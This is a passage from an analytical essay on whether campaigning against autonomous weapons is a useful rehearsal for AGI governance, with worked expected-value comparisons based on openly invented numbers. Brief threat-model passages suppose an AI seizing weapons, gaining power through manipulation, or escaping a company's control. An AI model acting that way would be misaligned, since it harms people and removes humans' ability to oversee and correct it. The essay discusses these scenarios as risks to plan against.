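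The sceptic also doubted that a ban was the right preparation for governing AGI. Most people want AGI to be developed safely rather than forbidden, so he thought governments would learn more from setting high standards for military AI than from banning it. Aguirre replied that nobody realistic expected a ban on every autonomous weapon, so armies could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems while diplomats practised agreeing on limits.

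Aguirre agreed with another reader that countries can race even when they all know they would be better off cooperating, because each fears that the others will cheat. A treaty would therefore be a useful rehearsal mainly if it included a way to detect or deter cheating, which is the hardest part to negotiate.

The rehearsal might also involve the wrong people. If private companies build AGI while looking for profitable products, rules for those companies may matter more than an arms treaty. Aguirre accepted that his argument would then carry less weight, but thought it sensible to prepare for several possibilities. An agreement on military cyber agents might be a closer rehearsal than one on drones, because it would also have to cover software that people can copy and hide, though that would make it harder to reach.

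### Whether the Geneva talks weaken the argument

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the November conference produced only a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding agreement was still possible. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained in WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

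The result counts against Aguirre's claim that autonomous weapons are an easy place to start. The sceptic warned in 2020 that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful in war. Ukraine has since built millions of drones, and Russia and the United States both resisted binding limits in Geneva. If autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, the prospects for an agreement on AGI look poor; otherwise, campaigners may have chosen the wrong issue to practise on.

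A supporter could answer that a rehearsal is meant to expose failures while the stakes are lower. In more than a decade of talks, diplomats have learned that one country can hold up everyone else under a consensus rule, and that even the word "negotiate" can become an obstacle. People planning for AGI therefore have good reason to start early and choose a forum without vetoes.

They can learn those lessons from the talks that have already happened, however, whether or not anyone gives more money to the campaign. The value of further campaigning depends on what it could still achieve:

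value of the rehearsal = increase in the chance of a weapons treaty × increase in the chance of an AGI agreement if that treaty exists

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a strong weapons treaty by 10 percentage points, and such a treaty would raise the chance of an AGI agreement by 5 points. The campaign then raises the chance of an AGI agreement by 0.5 points. If the result in Geneva showed that the campaign could raise the chance of a treaty by only 4 points, the 0.5 would fall to 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the result probably did lower the campaign's expected effect on the chance of a treaty, and there is no obvious reason why it would have raised the treaty's expected effect on the chance of an AGI agreement by enough to compensate.

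The Geneva talks could set a bad precedent. Governments that delayed a treaty faced few consequences, and they may expect the same if they delay an AGI agreement. Overall, the talks strengthened the case for preparing early for AGI but weakened the case for using autonomous weapons as practice. A binding agreement in 2028 that included the main military powers would reverse that judgement.

### Bogosian's case against a ban

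Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, argued in 2017 that people in effective altruism shouldn't try to stop autonomous weapons. He disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the U.S. Army Research Office, but said he had formed his opinions before that. In a longer essay in 2019, he concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that the weapons were more likely to do good than harm.

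His reply to the worry that leaders will start more wars if they risk no soldiers is partly arithmetic. If machines replaced all the soldiers, only civilians would die, so the total would rise only if wars became frequent enough to make up the difference:

increase in wars needed to cancel the saving = (1 ÷ civilian share of deaths) − 1

Bogosian used a historical estimate that about half of those killed in wars are civilians. At that share, automation would increase the number of deaths only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If civilians made up three-quarters of the dead, an increase of more than a third in the frequency of wars would be enough.

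The calculation assumes that both sides replace their soldiers. In an invented example, a war between a rich country and a poor one kills 5,000 civilians, 4,800 of the poor country's soldiers and 200 of the rich country's. If only the rich country replaces its soldiers, 9,800 people still die, and wars would need to become only about 2 percent more frequent to offset the reduction in deaths. The rich country's leaders are also the ones who would find war easier to start.

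Bogosian makes two other arguments that don't depend on casualty shares. The first is that remotely controlled vehicles also keep soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomy would leave much of the temptation to attack in place. The second is that militaries have strong reasons to make their AI reliable, and the standards they develop could improve civilian AI. The first argument is convincing on whether autonomy makes war politically easier, but it doesn't address Aguirre's fear of mass killing, because an army of piloted drones still needs many pilots.

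He is more optimistic about reliability than the evidence allows. He expected armies to use AI only once it was at least as good as people at avoiding errors. The Patriot system that shot down an American jet in 2003 shows that an army can misjudge this, and a government that is losing a war may accept a weapon that makes many mistakes.

By 2019 Bogosian thought the most important and neglected question was who would control autonomous weapons in a struggle for power inside a country. Soldiers sometimes abandon a ruler or refuse to fire on protesters, as they did during Sudan's revolution, but machines might not. He concluded that a treaty was a better aim than stirring up public hostility to the weapons, because he feared such hostility would weaken democracies more than their rivals.

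### Pandemics and loss of control

Some people in AI safety think autonomous weapons distract from superintelligence. Turchin reports this view and cites Bogosian's 2017 post for it, but Bogosian argued instead that a ban wasn't worth pursuing and that safety researchers should work with armies on standards.

Turchin disagrees with the view that drones are a distraction. He argues that if a country already had an enormous robotic army, even a simple program that told it to find and kill people could be catastrophic, without any superintelligence. He also thinks an AI only moderately smarter than people might seize existing weapons because it couldn't yet invent its own. Bogosian replies that a superintelligent AI would have many other ways to gain power, including manipulation and biotechnology, so taking away one kind of weapon wouldn't stop it. Both could be right about different systems,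 since existing weapons would matter most to a dangerous AI that could hijack them but couldn't yet gain power without them.

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, also puts other dangers first. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, it says that, of the weapons AI might help create, it worries most about engineered diseases. It considers AI-enabled cyberattacks unlikely to threaten human survival by themselves, though they could help cause a nuclear or biological disaster. It mentions autonomous weapons only as something hackers might access.

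The concern about disease is understandable because a biological virus kills directly, as a drone does, and copies itself, as a cyber agent does. It may also spread widely before anyone notices.

In late 2026 the 80,000 Hours website listed loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and great power conflict as its first four core problems. It put AI misuse, which includes cyberattacks, in a separate group of "emerging priorities". According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the main list runs broadly from the most pressing problems to the less pressing, but even those near the bottom are far more pressing than most problems people work on.

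80,000 Hours' ranking gives autonomous weapons no separate place, but this is weaker evidence against prioritizing them than it first appears. They could make great power conflict more likely, and they could help a small group seize a country whose soldiers would refuse to take part. Someone who accepted the whole ranking might therefore still work on autonomous weapons, for the reason Bogosian gave in 2019. A cyberattack could likewise help an AI escape control.

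The ranking also depends on what counts as a disaster. A donor who cares mainly about human extinction has good reason to put disease and loss of control ahead of a national blackout. The case for that order is weaker for a donor who wants to prevent any event that kills a million people, because a long failure of essential services across several continents could kill that many without threatening extinction. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that it is betting on AI changing the world soon, and that other problems might deserve more attention if AI progress stalls.

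### One problem: war between great powers

*Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022) advises donors to focus on how these weapons could affect great power conflict and nuclear war. Ruhl's employer, Founders Pledge, published its version as *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which calls the weapons a "threat multiplier". They could speed up decisions, add complexity that makes accidents and escalation more likely, and push rivals to compete at the expense of safety. Officers may also trust a machine's advice too readily (automation bias).

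Ruhl thinks donors neglect the risk of escalation. The largest campaign groups concentrate on the humanitarian case for a ban, while the few researchers who study escalation receive less money. He thinks confidence-building measures, practical steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, are more achievable than a binding ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such measures in 1972 to stop their warships from harassing each other. Ruhl would start with the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons, perhaps in talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every country.

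The summary of his report covers warning systems and software that advises commanders, but not cyberattacks. Adding cyberattacks is a natural extension, because the wargames described earlier suggest that leaders become bolder when they can hack an enemy's nuclear command. In the same talks, two countries could promise not to hack each other's nuclear command and agree on how autonomous ships should behave near each other's submarines. A donor who paid for those talks wouldn't have to decide which threat to put first.

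In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and American law adopted a similar position a few weeks later. Lerner says that Founders Pledge had funded unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese before the agreement, and he credits years of such work for it. The talks may have helped, but their timing doesn't prove it. The agreement was also easy to make, since neither government had announced a plan to hand the decision to a machine. Still, it shows that two rivals can agree on a limit to military AI without waiting for 128 countries.

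Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* suggests that policymakers may find military AI an easier subject than AI safety in general, because they already see its importance for American national security. But officials who consider a weapon vital to national security may listen closely to warnings about accidents and still refuse to limit it, as the American delegation did in Geneva.

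These measures work best when both sides want to avoid war. They would do little to stop a government that intended to massacre civilians, a gang that locked a hospital's files, or a cyber agent that had escaped from a company. Ruhl's approach therefore makes the most sense for someone who thinks most of the danger comes from nuclear escalation.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. One would improve the security of power and water systems, and the other would support limits on autonomous weapons. All numbers in this example are invented.

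There is a 2 percent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that kills 20,000 people, and the security programme would cut that risk by a tenth. There is a 4 percent chance that an attack with autonomous weapons kills 50,000, but the weapons programme would cut that risk by only a hundredth, because limits require the agreement of rival armies:

expected lives saved = chance of the disaster × deaths × share of the risk removed

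cyber: 0.02 × 20,000 × 0.1 = 40

weapons: 0.04 × 50,000 × 0.01 = 20

Autonomous weapons are the larger threat, with 2,000 expected deaths compared with 400 from cyberattacks, but the donor should choose the security programme because it removes a much larger share of the risk.

Now suppose each threat also makes a war that kills a billion people more likely. Autonomous weapons add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of that war, and AI-enabled cyberattacks add 0.001. If each programme cuts this added risk by the same share as before, then:

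cyber: 40 + (0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.1) = 1,040

weapons: 20 + (0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.01) = 1,020

The security programme is still slightly better, but direct deaths from attacks now make up less than 4 percent of the lives it saves and about 2 percent of those the weapons programme saves. The weapons programme would become the better choice if autonomous weapons added 0.0103 percentage points instead of 0.01. If they added 0.02, it would save 2,020 lives and be better by far.

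| Assumption | Lives saved by the cyber programme | Lives saved by the weapons programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths only | 40 | 20 | Cyber |
| War risk included | 1,040 | 1,020 | Cyber, barely |
| Weapons add twice as much war risk | 1,040 | 2,020 | Weapons |
| Weapons programme half as effective | 1,040 | 510 | Cyber |
| Both of these changes | 1,040 | 1,010 | Cyber, barely |

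Nobody can estimate the added chance of war precisely enough to settle such a close comparison, but an increase of 0.01 percentage points isn't an extreme assumption. 80,000 Hours estimates a one in three chance of a great power war before 2050. If one in ten such wars killed a billion people, the chance of a war that deadly would be about 3.3 percent, and autonomous weapons would account for about 1/330 of that chance.

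The example also shows when Ruhl's approach would be better than either programme. Together the two threats add 0.011 percentage points to the chance of war, or 110,000 expected deaths. If talks between great powers cost the same as a programme and removed 1% of that added risk, they would save an expected 1,100 lives, slightly more than either programme saves with the war risk included. If they removed only 0.5%, they would save 550 and be the worse choice.

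The security programme's results are easier to check, an advantage that these totals don't include. An engineer can check within a year whether a waterworks can run by hand, so a donor can find out whether the money achieved anything. Nobody could observe a fall of a few millionths in the chance of a nuclear war. Some donors will accept that uncertainty because so many lives are at stake, while others will prefer a smaller benefit that they can confirm.
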